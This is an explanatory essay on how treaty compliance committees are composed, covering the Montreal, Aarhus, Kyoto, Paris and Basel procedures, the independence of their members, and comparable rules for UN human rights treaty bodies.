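# Who sits on treaty compliance committees: composition, independence and the case of AI

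## What a compliance committee does and how its membership is set

A compliance committee is a small standing body, set up under a treaty, that examines whether the treaty's members, called *parties*, keep their obligations and recommends or decides a response. Most parties are states, though the European Union can be one too. Compliance committees are most common in environmental law, where the practice dates to 1992, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, created an Implementation Committee. Later treaties copied the idea with many variations.

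A compliance committee issues a *finding*, a stated conclusion on whether a party has complied. Under most treaties the finding goes to the *meeting of the parties* (called the "conference of the parties" in some treaties), which includes all parties, elects the committee and usually makes the final decision. The committee can therefore compel very little, and it depends on being believed. Handl argued in *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* (1997) that a committee's composition may affect the credibility of its work in individual cases, and even its authority as an institution.

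### Why treaties use committees beside courts

One state can in principle sue another in an international court for breaking a treaty, but this works badly for environmental treaties. As Handl explains, the law of state responsibility is based on a wrongdoer and a directly injured victim, and many breaches have no such victim. For example, a country that goes on making ozone-depleting chemicals harms everybody a little. Suspending the treaty in response, the classic sanction, defeats its purpose because it allows the other parties to pollute too. Many breaches also happen because a country lacks money or trained staff, which a court judgment does not provide.

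*The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* points out that states may also prefer committees because these leave them more control over the process and its result than a judge would. Handl warned that this flexibility may lead parties to think that the details of compliance, if not the principle, are negotiable.

Governments are reluctant to accuse one another, even before a committee. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* counts twelve cases in which one state referred another to an environmental compliance committee: nine under the Espoo Convention on cross-border environmental assessment, two under the Aarhus Convention and one under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Cases can also begin when the treaty's secretariat notices a gap in a party's reports, or when a party reports itself, as Belarus, Bulgaria,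 Poland and Russia did under the Montreal Protocol in 1995. A few treaties let members of the public complain.

### One case, from complaint to decision

The Aarhus Convention is one of those few. It gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and bring legal challenges. Two non-governmental organisations, Oekobuero and GLOBAL 2000, complained that the EU, which is a party to the convention, gave the public no way to contest the European Commission's decisions on state aid (subsidies that EU governments pay to companies) when those decisions broke environmental law.

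The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the convention. Its *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004), by which the parties set up the committee, sets out how the committee handles complaints. The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the convention. It sends the rest to the party concerned, which has five months to reply in writing, and it may hold a hearing. Both sides may take part in the committee's discussions, but not in preparing or adopting the findings. They see a draft of the findings, and the committee must take their comments into account.

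In the state aid case, the committee found on 17 March 2021 that the EU was in breach and recommended new legislation. The matter then passed to the meeting of the parties, which can respond with measures ranging from advice and recommendations through formal cautions to suspending a party's special rights under the convention. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the parties "exceptionally" agreed by consensus in October 2021 to postpone the decision to their next ordinary session, four years away. The Council of the EU records that they did so at the EU's own request.

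In May 2025, the Commission amended its state aid rules and introduced an internal review procedure. The campaign group ClientEarth criticised the timing in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (2025), describing the EU as "rushing to finally implement" the findings. The committee nevertheless concluded in a draft report that the EU had done what it recommended. At the November session, the parties adopted their decisions on all the individual compliance cases except the one on the United Kingdom, which they postponed, according to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025).

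So the EU changed its rules before the meeting of the parties had endorsed anything. The finding evidently had some effect before it was endorsed, but it is hard to say how much, because the approaching session was a deadline and the fullest account comes from the Commission, whose decisions were under review. The EU's votes also matter, because it can easily block a decision, though it cannot pass one alone. When consensus fails, a decision on substance needs three-quarters of the votes cast. That is 36 of 48 if all parties are present, and the EU has 27.

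A party without such weight can fare differently. In 2021 Belarus resisted a draft decision about its own compliance, and the other parties called a vote. Belarus left the convention the following year.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of endorsement. The Commission considers an endorsed finding to be an official interpretation of the convention that binds the parties. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg argue that findings do not bind directly, but that endorsement shows a consensus among the parties on how to read the treaty, which later readers should take into account. The committee under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, by contrast, adopts its decisions itself and reports to the plenary once a year, but it may not impose penalties.

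### Courts, inspectorates and scientific panels

A compliance committee resembles several other bodies, and the differences affect who ought to sit on it. A court hears adversaries and gives a judgment that binds them. The Montreal committee, by contrast, looks for an "amicable solution", in the words of UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), the procedure under which it works. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

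Compliance committees mostly work from written documents, whereas an inspectorate sends its own staff to look at sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. The Aarhus committee may gather information in a party's territory only with that party's consent, and the Montreal committee may do so only at the party's invitation.

Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific advisory panels study technical questions, while the compliance committee reviews how individual parties are meeting their obligations. At their meeting in November 2025, the parties asked two expert panels to look further into why reported emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product and potent greenhouse gas, do not match the emissions that atmospheric measurements imply. They also asked the Implementation Committee to review the situation of Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe,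 which had not reported their 2024 data on time (UNEP, *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, 2025).

The two kinds of question can overlap. If the panels traced the unexplained HFC-23 to factories in one country, their scientists would become *fact-finders*, people who establish technical facts on which others base a finding. That country's government would probably start to care who those scientists were.

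### The choices behind a membership rule

Anyone drafting a membership rule first has to decide whether a seat belongs to a state or to a person. Under the Montreal procedure, the meeting elects ten parties, and each party then tells the secretariat who will represent it. The Aarhus parties elect named people, who serve "in their personal capacity". This means that they take no instructions from a government, but what else it requires is disputed. Handl leaned towards individuals because attendance at the Montreal committee had proved a problem.

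The qualifications members need depend on whether the meeting chooses countries or individuals. The Montreal text sets none, which makes sense if the meeting is choosing countries. Aarhus members must be persons of "high moral character and recognized competence" in the convention's fields, and some should have legal experience. Members of the Paris committee should have competence in relevant scientific, technical, socioeconomic or legal fields, according to the decision reproduced in Gender Climate Tracker's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*.

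Usually only governments nominate candidates, often through the UN regional groups, the five informal groups (African, Asia-Pacific, Eastern European, Latin American and Caribbean, and Western European and other states) that countries use to share out posts. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records the parties to the Montreal Protocol electing one nominee from each group by acclamation. The Aarhus Convention is unusual in letting environmental organisations nominate candidates alongside governments. The meeting of the parties still elects the members, by consensus if possible and otherwise by secret ballot.

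Handl thought it self-evident that a committee becomes less effective as it grows, though he offered no data and acknowledged that a larger one might better reflect the interests at stake. The Aarhus committee began with eight members and now has nine, according to the barristers' chambers FTB. The Kyoto text in UNFCCC (2005), a document of the UN climate convention, provides for twenty members, who work in two branches of ten, one to help parties comply and one to enforce.

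Compliance committees differ more in their terms of office than in their size. A party elected to the Montreal Protocol's committee sits for two years, may be re-elected once, and must then stay off the committee for at least a year. Under the original Aarhus Convention rules, a member serves from one ordinary meeting of the parties until the second ordinary meeting after it, and half the seats come up for election at each meeting. The longer Aarhus term leaves members less exposed to the next election, although they can still be re-elected.

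The last choice is how the committee makes decisions. Aarhus members must make every effort to adopt their report by consensus. If they fail, the report must reflect all members' views, so a lone dissenter can record an objection but cannot block the report. The Montreal procedure sets no voting rule for its committee, but it bars any party involved in a matter from helping to draft or adopt the recommendations on it. This is a simple form of *recusal*, a member's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict of interest.

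The table compares two of the older committees with the two climate committees and the committee of the Protocol on Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers, a sister treaty to Aarhus. The entries for that protocol follow the draft rules in UNECE's *Structure and Functions of the Compliance Committee* (2007).

| Treaty | Size | Capacity of members | Regional formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 10 parties | State representatives | "Equitable geographical distribution"; in 2026, two parties from each UN regional group |
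| Aarhus Convention | 8 people at first, now 9 | Personal capacity | No quota; the parties should consider geographical distribution; no two members from one state |
| Pollutant registers protocol (draft rules) | 9 people | Personal capacity | No quota; "adequate geographical distribution"; no two members from one state |
| Kyoto Protocol | 20 people in two branches of 10 | Individual capacity | In each branch: one from each UN regional group, one from small island states, two from industrialised parties, two from the rest |
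| Paris Agreement | 12 people | Individual expert capacity | Two from each UN regional group, one from small island states, one from the least developed countries |

Committees made up of individuals rather than states differ in how strictly they allocate seats by region. Under the climate treaties, members serve in a personal capacity and answer to no government, but a strict quota reserves their seats for particular regions. The Aarhus Convention has a softer rule, perhaps because nearly all its parties are in or near Europe, which leaves fewer regions to divide the seats among.

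### Independence and impartiality

Much of the argument about membership depends on the difference between independence and impartiality, which people often use interchangeably. *Independence* is freedom from outside control over a member's decisions, and it depends on the rules on selection, tenure, pay and instructions. *Impartiality* is the absence of bias for or against a side in a particular case.

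Independence and impartiality are different qualities, and a committee member can have one without the other. Suppose a committee has to judge a complaint about a canal that one state is digging through a wetland on its neighbour's border. A retired professor who takes orders from nobody but spent years campaigning against this canal is independent but not impartial. A serving diplomat from a distant country with no stake in the canal and no opinion about it is impartial, but he is not independent because his ministry could tell him how to vote.

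The two need different rules. A ban on taking instructions would not help with the professor, who never took any. Recusal would remove her from the canal case but would not help with the diplomat, whose problem arises in every case the committee hears. Every member of the Aarhus committee makes a solemn declaration to act "impartially and conscientiously" before taking up the post. In 2025 the European Commission nominated one of its own legal staff to the committee, then withdrew the nomination after objections that a serving official would not be independent, whatever he or she declared.

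## State representatives and members in a personal capacity

The Commission's failed nomination raised the question of whether someone the parties elect as an individual may keep working for a government. Choosing individuals rather than states as members does not settle this. Treaties differ on the point, sometimes despite nearly identical wording. The question does not arise under the Montreal Protocol, because the members are governments.

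### Countries as members

The parties to the Montreal Protocol elect countries to their Implementation Committee, and each country chooses its own representative. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/18* records that the parties confirmed Chile, Czechia, Iran, Kenya and the United States for a second year at their 2024 meeting. They also chose Benin, the Dominican Republic, Montenegro, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia for 2025 and 2026. The United States and Iran therefore served together throughout 2024 and 2025, including after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

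All ten member countries attended the committee's meeting in Nairobi on 31 October and 1 November 2025. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) lists their thirteen representatives, all public officials. Five countries, including Iran, sent the head or coordinator of the national ozone office. The United States sent a lawyer from its Environmental Protection Agency, and Chile sent its ambassador in Nairobi and the coordinator of its ozone unit. The parties had chosen Linda Kosgei of Kenya by name as the committee's vice-president for the year, but Kenya sent someone else to this meeting, which it could do because the seat belongs to the country.

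Most of the work is checking figures. Governments report each year on the chemicals the treaty controls, and the secretariat compares their totals with the limits. If a total is too high, the secretariat writes to the government and gives it three months to reply. The committee then reviews the case and agrees either its own recommendation or a draft decision for the meeting of the parties. Zambia, for instance, attributed an excess to a typing error and sent new data while the committee was sitting. The new figures were also over the limit, so the committee went ahead with a draft decision.

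The most serious case of 2025 concerned North Korea. In 2020 it had undertaken to cut its consumption of HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons, coolant gases that damage the ozone layer) from 72.27 to 33.20 ODP-tonnes by 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. The ODP-tonne is a unit that weights each gas by the harm it does to ozone. North Korea narrowly missed its 2021 target, consuming 58.03 ODP-tonnes against a promised 58.00, and blamed a calculation error. It missed its 2023 targets by much more, consuming 57.76 ODP-tonnes and producing 24.77 when it had promised to produce none. In 2024 it again exceeded its limits for both consumption and production, though by less.

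Earlier in 2025, a North Korean representative appeared before the committee and said that his government had received no technology or money from abroad, and that it regarded both as preconditions for carrying out its plan. North Korea had set this condition when it submitted the plan in 2020, and the committee's president at the time told the parties that the plan would depend on outside assistance. The committee nevertheless warned that it would recommend stronger measures unless North Korea answered its questions, and North Korea did not answer. At the Nairobi meeting, several members said that North Korea had by now had enough requests and cautions, and the committee sent a draft decision to the parties.

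The parties adopted it the following week. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, no party may trade in HCFCs with North Korea until that country returns to compliance, "as recommended by the Implementation Committee", or until the parties decide otherwise. The stated purpose is to "assist" North Korea. The parties criticize North Korea for failing to explain its figures but do not mention its argument about missing aid. A court would probably have had to address that argument before imposing a penalty.

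The parties adopted all nine draft decisions that the committee put forward. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), a daily observer's account of the talks, mentions no objection to any of them. The drafts changed slightly before adoption. Oman, for example, was removed from a list of countries that had yet to report a licensing system. Apart from the trade suspension, the decisions required little. One closed Libya's case, another approved corrected data from eleven countries, and in most of the others the parties requested missing data, an explanation or a plan. The parties found it much harder to agree on who should fill a vacant seat on the committee, and argued about it past midnight.

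### The argument for state members

One argument for a committee of governments is that its drafts carry authority. When officials from ten governments have agreed on a draft, those governments have accepted it or at least had the chance to object, so the remaining parties can expect it to pass in the plenary. This matters most when governments have to carry out the measure themselves. The suspension of trade with North Korea works only if exporting countries refuse to license the shipments, and several of the officials at the Nairobi meeting ran the offices that deal with such matters at home.

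It is less clear that the plenary adopted the nine decisions because of the members' authority. China, North Korea's largest trading partner, had no seat on the committee in 2025. It could give its view in the plenary, as it could have done if ten experts serving in a personal capacity had written the draft.

A state representative can commit her government only because it can instruct her, and her ministry may care about matters unrelated to ozone, such as a loan or a military alliance. Outsiders would not find out, because the committee's reports attribute remarks to "one member" or "several members" and so don't show which government pressed for what. A defender of the Montreal model could reply that the arrangement is at least open about whom each member serves, so everyone in the room knows that the American lawyer speaks for the United States and can discount her remarks accordingly.

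Officials also know what governments can do in practice. For example, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, had gone well above its limit for consumption of HFCs, the climate-warming gases that replaced HCFCs, and proposed to return below it only in 2034. It cited a volcanic eruption in 2021, the pandemic and the rebuilding that followed. Committee members had the secretariat query the long schedule and received a reply by email before the meeting ended. Many still thought the schedule too long, and one suggested ending it in 2029.

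Another member then said it made little sense to demand a new schedule until Saint Vincent had submitted its national HFC plan to the fund that pays for such work in developing countries. The parties' final decision follows that order, requiring Saint Vincent to revise its schedule after the fund's executive committee has approved the plan. A law professor might well have set a deadline that the country could not meet.

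Officials may be lenient when they judge their friends. Somebody who runs an ozone office knows how easily data go missing, has probably met the official whose data are late, and may have to explain her own country's figures next year. In Saint Vincent's case, however, the members asked for more than the country had offered, which is weak evidence against leniency.

Two other cases from the same meeting are more relevant, because Iran sat on the committee and the countries under review included North Korea and Israel. Iran has long had friendly relations with North Korea, yet the committee's report contains no dissent from the draft that suspended North Korea's trade. Iran had also fought a twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Israel had consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60. It reported the excess itself, explained that its defence and health sectors had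 needed the gases during armed conflict, and said it was working on a plan to return to compliance. The committee asked for the plan by the end of March 2026 and invited Israel to send a representative to its next meeting.

Israel's treatment was mild. Zambia's excess was smaller in proportion to its limit, yet Zambia received a draft decision that declared it in non-compliance and cautioned it about further measures. The difference has an ordinary explanation, since Israel had come forward on its own while Zambia had let its three months run out. There is no sign that Iran's presence made things worse for Israel. But Iran had little to gain from a harsher line over an excess of 2.73 ODP-tonnes, and its representative may have had no instructions on the point. A case involving a threat to Iran's own security would be a much harder test.

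The remaining argument for state members is that judging others commits a government to the standard it applies. A government that has told its peers that late data are a serious matter will find it awkward to argue the opposite when its own data are late. Because terms last two years, many governments eventually serve. A government rebuked by other governments also cannot easily dismiss the criticism as the opinion of outsiders with no experience of governing.

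Taking turns also gives governments a reason to trade favours. Governments that expect to judge one another eventually each have an interest in a lenient committee, and one that needs support on another matter can offer leniency in return, even without an explicit agreement. The 2025 report shows no sign of such a trade, though a summary that names no speakers would be unlikely to show one.

Ozone cases leave less room for favouritism than most, because the committee usually only has to check whether a country's production or consumption exceeded its limit. A committee under a treaty like the Aarhus Convention may have to decide whether a government gave its citizens a fair chance to be heard, which leaves far more room to favour that government. The Montreal committee's good record, if it is good, may therefore owe as much to the subject of its cases as to its membership.

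### What "personal capacity" means

Many treaties provide for elected committee members who serve in a personal or individual capacity. The phrase has two meanings. In some treaties, it governs how members behave once elected, so a member may work for a ministry but must make her own decisions on the committee. In others, it is a condition of membership that excludes anyone who works for a ministry.

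Drafters can forbid instructions outright. *Procedures and practices relating to conflict of interest* (2010), a comparison of treaty bodies by the UNFCCC secretariat, describes the rules for the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Its members work "on a personal basis as experts", whoever nominated them, and must "accept no instructions from" governments, industries or campaign groups. Seats on the Protocol's compliance committee, however, belong to governments. The parties evidently wanted independent people to establish the facts and governments to decide how to respond.

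The climate treaties interpret personal capacity less strictly. Members of the Kyoto Protocol's committee serve in an individual capacity but may still represent their countries in the negotiations. UNFCCC (2010) reproduces the understanding that the committee reached on this double role in 2010. Belonging to a national delegation while sitting on the committee "does not constitute in or of itself a conflict of interest" and is not incompatible with independence and impartiality. The committee accepted that the two roles could conflict in particular circumstances, and it told members to "exercise due diligence" when that happened.

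Croatia had complained about such a combination a few months earlier. In November 2009 the committee's enforcement branch took its final decision in a case about Croatia's emissions accounting. In December Croatia alleged for the first time that Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member, had an "evident conflict of interest". It said he had helped prepare the preliminary finding after serving in the EU delegation at a 2006 climate conference in Nairobi. There the EU had formally reserved its position on whether a concession Croatia had obtained under the UN climate convention also applied under the Kyoto Protocol. Croatia repeated the charge in its appeal.

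Croatia complained of a lack of impartiality. Kuokkanen's delegation had already taken a position on a point that mattered to Croatia, whether or not he received instructions in 2009. The committee's understanding recognises that conflicts can arise in particular cases. The party concerned is expected to raise a conflict as soon as it knows the facts, and no later than the hearing, and the committee's bureau may discuss the evidence informally with the member. Croatia raised its complaint only after the final decision, which would have been too late under this timetable.

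The Paris Agreement's rules are similar. Members serve in an "individual expert capacity", which does not exclude serving officials. The stakes are also lower than they were under Kyoto, so a member's loyalty to her ministry can do less harm. When the Paris committee met in April 2025, most parties had not yet submitted their new national climate plans. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee moves into new phase* (2025) reports that the committee responded with reminder letters and gave the parties extra time to answer them.

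The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a third arrangement. Its committee members serve "objectively and in the best interests of the Convention", which describes how they should approach the work but leaves open whether they represent their governments. Some members did represent governments, and at the committee's seventh session they raised the difficulty of doing so while also serving the Convention's interests. According to UNFCCC, the committee decided that a member could withdraw from a matter because of a "potential" conflict of interest.

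That helps with an occasional awkward case, but not much with the problem the members had raised, because a government representative remains one in every case. The Basel members also seem to have understood their duties. If a rule requires a member to be objective while her employer can still tell her what to conclude, she has two duties that will sometimes conflict, and she must choose between them. Members of the compliance group of the London Protocol, on the dumping of waste at sea, serve under nearly the same formula, "objectively and in the interest of promoting compliance".

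The biosafety committee of the Cartagena Protocol, which deals with genetically modified organisms, combines the two formulas. Its members serve "objectively" and "in their personal capacity". When the committee reviewed its conflict rules, it concluded that this wording and an existing rule on conflicts gave members enough general guidance, and it took no further action.

The Aarhus Convention has the strictest practice, which excludes government officials, although its text is no stricter than the others. UNECE's *Decision I/7* (2004) says members "shall serve in their personal capacity". It does not expressly ban officials, and it has no ban on instructions like the one for the ozone panel. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that, ever since the committee began, people have understood the phrase to rule out anyone serving in the executive branch of a party, because members must both be and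 appear independent. They cite as a precedent Eva Kruzikova, a sitting member who resigned when she took a permanent government post.

A single resignation would be thin evidence for a rule if anybody disputed it, but even the Commission, as its critics report its argument in 2025, asked only for different treatment. The people whom the parties elect also fit the pattern. In 2021, according to ClientEarth's *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, the new members were a German professor, Thomas Schomerus, and Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General. (Advocates General advise the judges of the EU's Court of Justice.)

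There are good reasons for Aarhus to be stricter than Kyoto or Basel. Members of the public can bring complaints to its committee, and an environmental group that accuses a ministry of ignoring it would have little faith in a panel of people from other ministries. A text published by the Council of the EU also points out that no party can appeal against the findings. The parties therefore have to be careful about who writes them, since a biased finding can't be corrected on appeal.

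### The Aarhus election of November 2025

This practice had never been set out in a document that everyone had signed, and in 2025 the European Commission tested it by nominating a member of its Legal Service, which advises the Commission on law and defends it in court, for a seat on the committee. Under the Aarhus rules, nominations are due twelve weeks before the meeting of the parties, which opened in Geneva on 17 November, so the Commission would normally have had to name its candidate in August.

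At the meeting, the committee's chair, Áine Ryall, objected, as did Norway and Switzerland. According to the Council of the EU, they argued that electing a serving official of an executive branch would go against the committee's practice. Langrand (2025), who covered the meeting for Geneva Solutions, reported that the chair had threatened to resign if the parties elected the Commission's candidate. EU delegates were still discussing the nomination on 20 November, the last day of the meeting.

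Barritt and Leino-Sandberg describe stronger pressure than the Council does. They say that non-governmental organisations also resisted the nomination and that other committee members might have left with the chair. The Council mentions the objections but not the threat to leave. The two legal scholars openly criticise the Commission's conduct in Geneva, but Langrand's report supports them on this point.

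The Commission's argument is known mainly through these critics, who may not have put it as well as the Commission would. The Commission is said to have argued that it should not be compared with a national government, because it is the independent guardian of legality in the EU and monitors compliance with EU law. The rest of the argument can be inferred. The practice excludes officials because a ministry has policies to defend and may pressure its staff. If the Commission's job is to uphold the law, including against the EU's own member states, then a career Commission lawyer is already used to putting the law before any government's convenience. On this view, the reason for the practice does not apply to the Commission, even if the practice does.

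This argument has some merit. The Commission regularly takes member states to court, and an official from its Legal Service would know more about EU environmental law than most candidates. The text of the decision did not exclude the nominee either, and employment by the Commission would not have barred the same person from election to the Kyoto committee.

But the argument treats the Commission as an impartial overseer, when under the Aarhus Convention it also represents a party, the EU. In the state aid case, the committee had found the EU in breach over the Commission's own decisions. The Commission put its lawyer forward at a meeting whose agenda included a text on the EU's compliance. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg also point to the EU staff regulations, under which officials must act "solely with the interests of the Union in mind" and owe the Union loyalty. An Aarhus committee member sometimes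 has to conclude that the Union has broken the convention, and it is hard to see how one person could promise both to do that and to act solely in the Union's interests.

The argument would also apply to national governments. Most have lawyers whose job is to keep ministers within the law, and a justice ministry could call itself a guardian of legality with about as much right as the Commission. If the parties accepted an exception for the Commission, they would find it hard to justify refusing the same exception to Norway or Azerbaijan.

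Withdrawing from cases against the EU would have solved only part of the nominee's problem. Twenty-seven of the convention's parties are EU member states, and much of their environmental law comes from the EU. The Commission can learn a good deal about its own position from a finding on how one of them handles an EU rule. The nominee might have had to withdraw from a large share of the committee's work, or stay on and invite a challenge every time.

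The Commission eventually agreed to a compromise candidate, and the parties elected new committee members from France, Hungary, Ukraine, Armenia, Lithuania and Iceland. If the parties had not reached consensus, they would have voted by secret ballot, and the EU's 27 votes might have elected the Commission's candidate.

A ballot would have been unusual but possible. At the same session the parties voted, at Azerbaijan's request, on re-electing the convention's special rapporteur on environmental defenders, which was only the second formal vote in the convention's history. The Commission may have judged that a victory was not worth a public vote followed by the chair's resignation. Some EU governments may also have had doubts, since they too would have had to explain the choice.

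The objectors kept a serving official off the committee but did not get a written rule. According to the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026), the EU and its member states declared strong support for an "independent" committee at a working meeting in Geneva in June 2026. They also backed a British suggestion that the parties might revisit Decision I/7 if necessary, but insisted that this did not prejudge the result.

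The words "personal capacity" appear in Decision I/7. The June discussion was about the compliance procedure in general, and the EU did not propose to change who may sit on the committee. If the parties reopen the decision, someone could propose adding the exclusion of officials to it, and someone else could propose adding the Commission's exception. Until then, the practice depends on people defending it at each election, as Ryall did in 2025.

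### One lawyer under each set of rules

The table shows how the treaties' rules differ by applying them to one imaginary candidate. She is a lawyer in her country's environment ministry and has negotiated the treaty for her government for ten years. She knows the text better than almost anyone, and colleagues in other delegations trust her.

| Treaty | Capacity in which members serve | Could she sit on the committee? |
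|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The member is the country | Yes, as her government's representative |
| Basel Convention | "Objectively and in the best interests of the Convention" | Yes, and she may withdraw from a case that puts her in difficulty |
| Kyoto Protocol | Individual capacity | Yes, and she may stay on her country's delegation |
| Paris Agreement | "Individual expert capacity" | Yes, on the wording |
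| Aarhus Convention | "In their personal capacity" | No, by established practice, while she works for the ministry |

Suppose a committee member's government is negotiating a gas contract with a neighbouring country that the committee is about to find in breach. Her minister telephones and asks her to get the finding delayed until the contract is signed.

A member of the Montreal Protocol committee represents her government, so she can follow its instructions. This may annoy the other members, but they know whom she represents and can outargue her or ask her ambassador what is going on.

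On the Basel committee, the call puts her in the position its members worried about. Delay would serve her ministry but not the convention. She may withdraw from the case, but then the committee loses her knowledge just when the case has become difficult. If she stays and argues for delay, she can always find a respectable reason, such as the need for more data.

The Kyoto and Paris rules ought to give the lawyer a clearer answer, because she serves as an individual and the minister should not be calling her. But he still decides on her next posting. If she gives way, her colleagues will think an independent expert is recommending patience, and they will have less reason to discount her view than the Montreal members would. In this respect, the milder version of personal capacity may be worse than open representation, because it makes a government's position look like an independent opinion.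 Nobody knows how often this happens, since neither the minister nor the lawyer would have any reason to mention the call.

Some officials would refuse to follow a minister's advice, and the words "individual capacity" give them a legal reason to cite. A lawyer who can tell her minister that the treaty forbids her to take his advice is in a better position than one who can cite only her conscience. The wording probably makes some difference to people who already want to behave well, but it gives little protection against those who do not, or against a minister who is willing to put pressure on officials.

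Under the Aarhus practice, serving ministry officials do not sit on the committee, so a minister has no subordinate there to influence. The committee loses an official's expertise among its members, and there may not be many people outside government who know the subject as well. This loss is limited because an official could stand for election after leaving the ministry. Meanwhile, Decision I/7 allows the committee to "seek the services of experts and advisers", so it could ask a serving official to explain how a permit system works, or how long a new law takes to pass, without giving her a part in the finding. If her minister tried to influence that advice, the members could still weigh it against other evidence and reach their own conclusion.

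## How expert members are chosen and protected from pressure

Barring serving officials from membership, as Aarhus practice does, removes only one source of pressure. A law professor has no minister to obey, but she usually needs a government to nominate her, and to renominate her if she wants a second term. The same government may fund her university or decide whether she becomes a judge. A treaty clause requiring members to serve in their "personal capacity" obliges her to act independently, but other rules have to protect her from these pressures.

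The most detailed rules of this kind come from human rights law. Ten UN committees, known as treaty bodies, monitor how states carry out human rights treaties, and all their members serve in a personal or individual capacity. The treaties do not define the phrase, according to the United Nations' *Handbook for Human Rights Treaty Body Members* (2015), and the requirement has not stopped governments from pressuring members. In 1990, about twenty years after its members began serving in a personal capacity, the committee on racial discrimination protested that governments and others were trying to influence them, especially those leading the review of a particular country.

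### The two fullest texts

The Human Rights Committee, whose eighteen members monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, published guidelines for its members in 1998. UNFCCC quotes the main passages. Nobody may remove members during their term, and they answer "only to the Committee and their own conscience", not to their states. Under the guidelines, members should also stay out of political bodies that deal with human rights, at the UN or elsewhere, and should not advise or represent any government in a matter that might come before the committee.

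In June 2012 the chairs of all ten treaty bodies met in Addis Ababa and endorsed a common text, the United Nations' *Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of members* (2012). These Addis Ababa guidelines repeat much of the 1998 text and add that a "reasonable observer" must also see the member as independent and impartial. They state that political ties to the executive branch compromise a member's independence, but the rule that follows is vague. Members must avoid functions that are incompatible with the duties of an independent expert, and they must decide for themselves whether running a ministry department is such a function.

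The newer Addis Ababa guidelines are weaker than the 1998 guidelines on members advising governments. Under the 1998 guidelines, members should refuse such work if the matter might reach their committee. The Addis Ababa guidelines allow a member to accept it if she takes "all necessary measures" to avoid a conflict of interest.

Enforcement of the guidelines depends first on the member's conscience, then on a reminder from the chair, and finally on whatever measures the committee thinks necessary. The guidelines bind members but not the governments that nominate and elect them. For example, the Committee on Migrant Workers was one of eight treaty bodies that had endorsed the guidelines by March 2015, yet Geneva Academy's *New Paper Examines the Diversity in Membership* puts the share of government representatives on the committee at more than 80%.

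### Nomination and election

Most of the human rights treaties let each state nominate one person, who must be its own national. A government that wants a loyal member can therefore nominate one. An open competition makes this harder. In 2006, before the first election to the UN subcommittee that visits prisons to prevent torture, the British government advertised for a candidate in a national newspaper. It ruled out civil servants and anyone else with a government post. Two senior officials and one outsider interviewed a shortlist. Ministers then picked one of the candidates the panel preferred, so anyone they favoured would first have had to do well at interview.

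Few rules require anything like this. The disability convention calls for consultation with disabled people and their organisations, but the treaties prescribe no particular selection procedure. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has encouraged states to avoid nominating people whose jobs might expose them to pressure, but states are free to ignore the advice. One nominee on a recent UN list of candidates for the Human Rights Committee reported currently heading the human rights department in a justice ministry. The same nominee was also government co-agent before the European Court of Human Rights, a job that involves defending the government when people accuse it of violating their rights.

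Vetting could catch such cases, but there is very little of it. The UN secretariat collects CVs of up to five pages, has them translated and circulates them to the parties, but it cannot guarantee to do this for late nominations. Outside groups have tried to fill the gap. GQUAL Campaign's *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* reports that the campaign and its partners held a public dialogue with candidates before the 2026 elections to the Human Rights Committee. Such an event lets people question nominees about their ties to their governments. However, governments do not have to act on the answers, and because they vote by secret ballot, nobody can tell which of them took the answers into account.

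Governments also trade votes, with one state supporting another's candidate in return for a vote elsewhere. The UN human rights official Ibrahim Salama criticised this "horse trading" at a meeting on treaty body elections held by TB-Net (2017), a network of non-governmental organisations. It evidently continues despite secret ballots, which ought to discourage it because neither side can check that the other kept the bargain. An open national competition does not help either, because the best candidate in Britain can still lose to someone whose government had more votes to offer.

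Precisely worded qualifications give the other parties a reason to reject a poor candidate. Most of the human rights treaties require "high moral standing" and competence in the field. The United Nations handbook notes that the treaties do not define moral standing, and its only example of someone who lacks it is a person who has misused UN funds. The treaty on torture prevention is more demanding and requires proven professional experience in the administration of justice, for example in criminal law or in running prisons or police forces. A government would find it difficult to present a retired trade negotiator as qualified under this rule, but it could still nominate a prison director who follows its instructions.

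### Who gets elected

On average, 44% of treaty body members have a professional background in the executive branch of their state, according to the Geneva Academy. Some of these members may no longer work for the government, and an ambassador who retired ten years ago may be freer from government pressure than a professor who hopes to become one. Women held 70 of the 172 seats in August 2015, but 22 of those were on the 23-member committee on discrimination against women. They held just under a third of the seats on the other nine bodies.

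In *Electing the Experts*, the political scientist Carraro (2019) used a survey and 40 semi-structured interviews to study how members are elected to these committees and how independent and expert they are. She found the elections highly political, but judged the committees' overall level of independent expertise "surprisingly high". She also argued that a committee, as a group, may keep some independence from the states that elected it.

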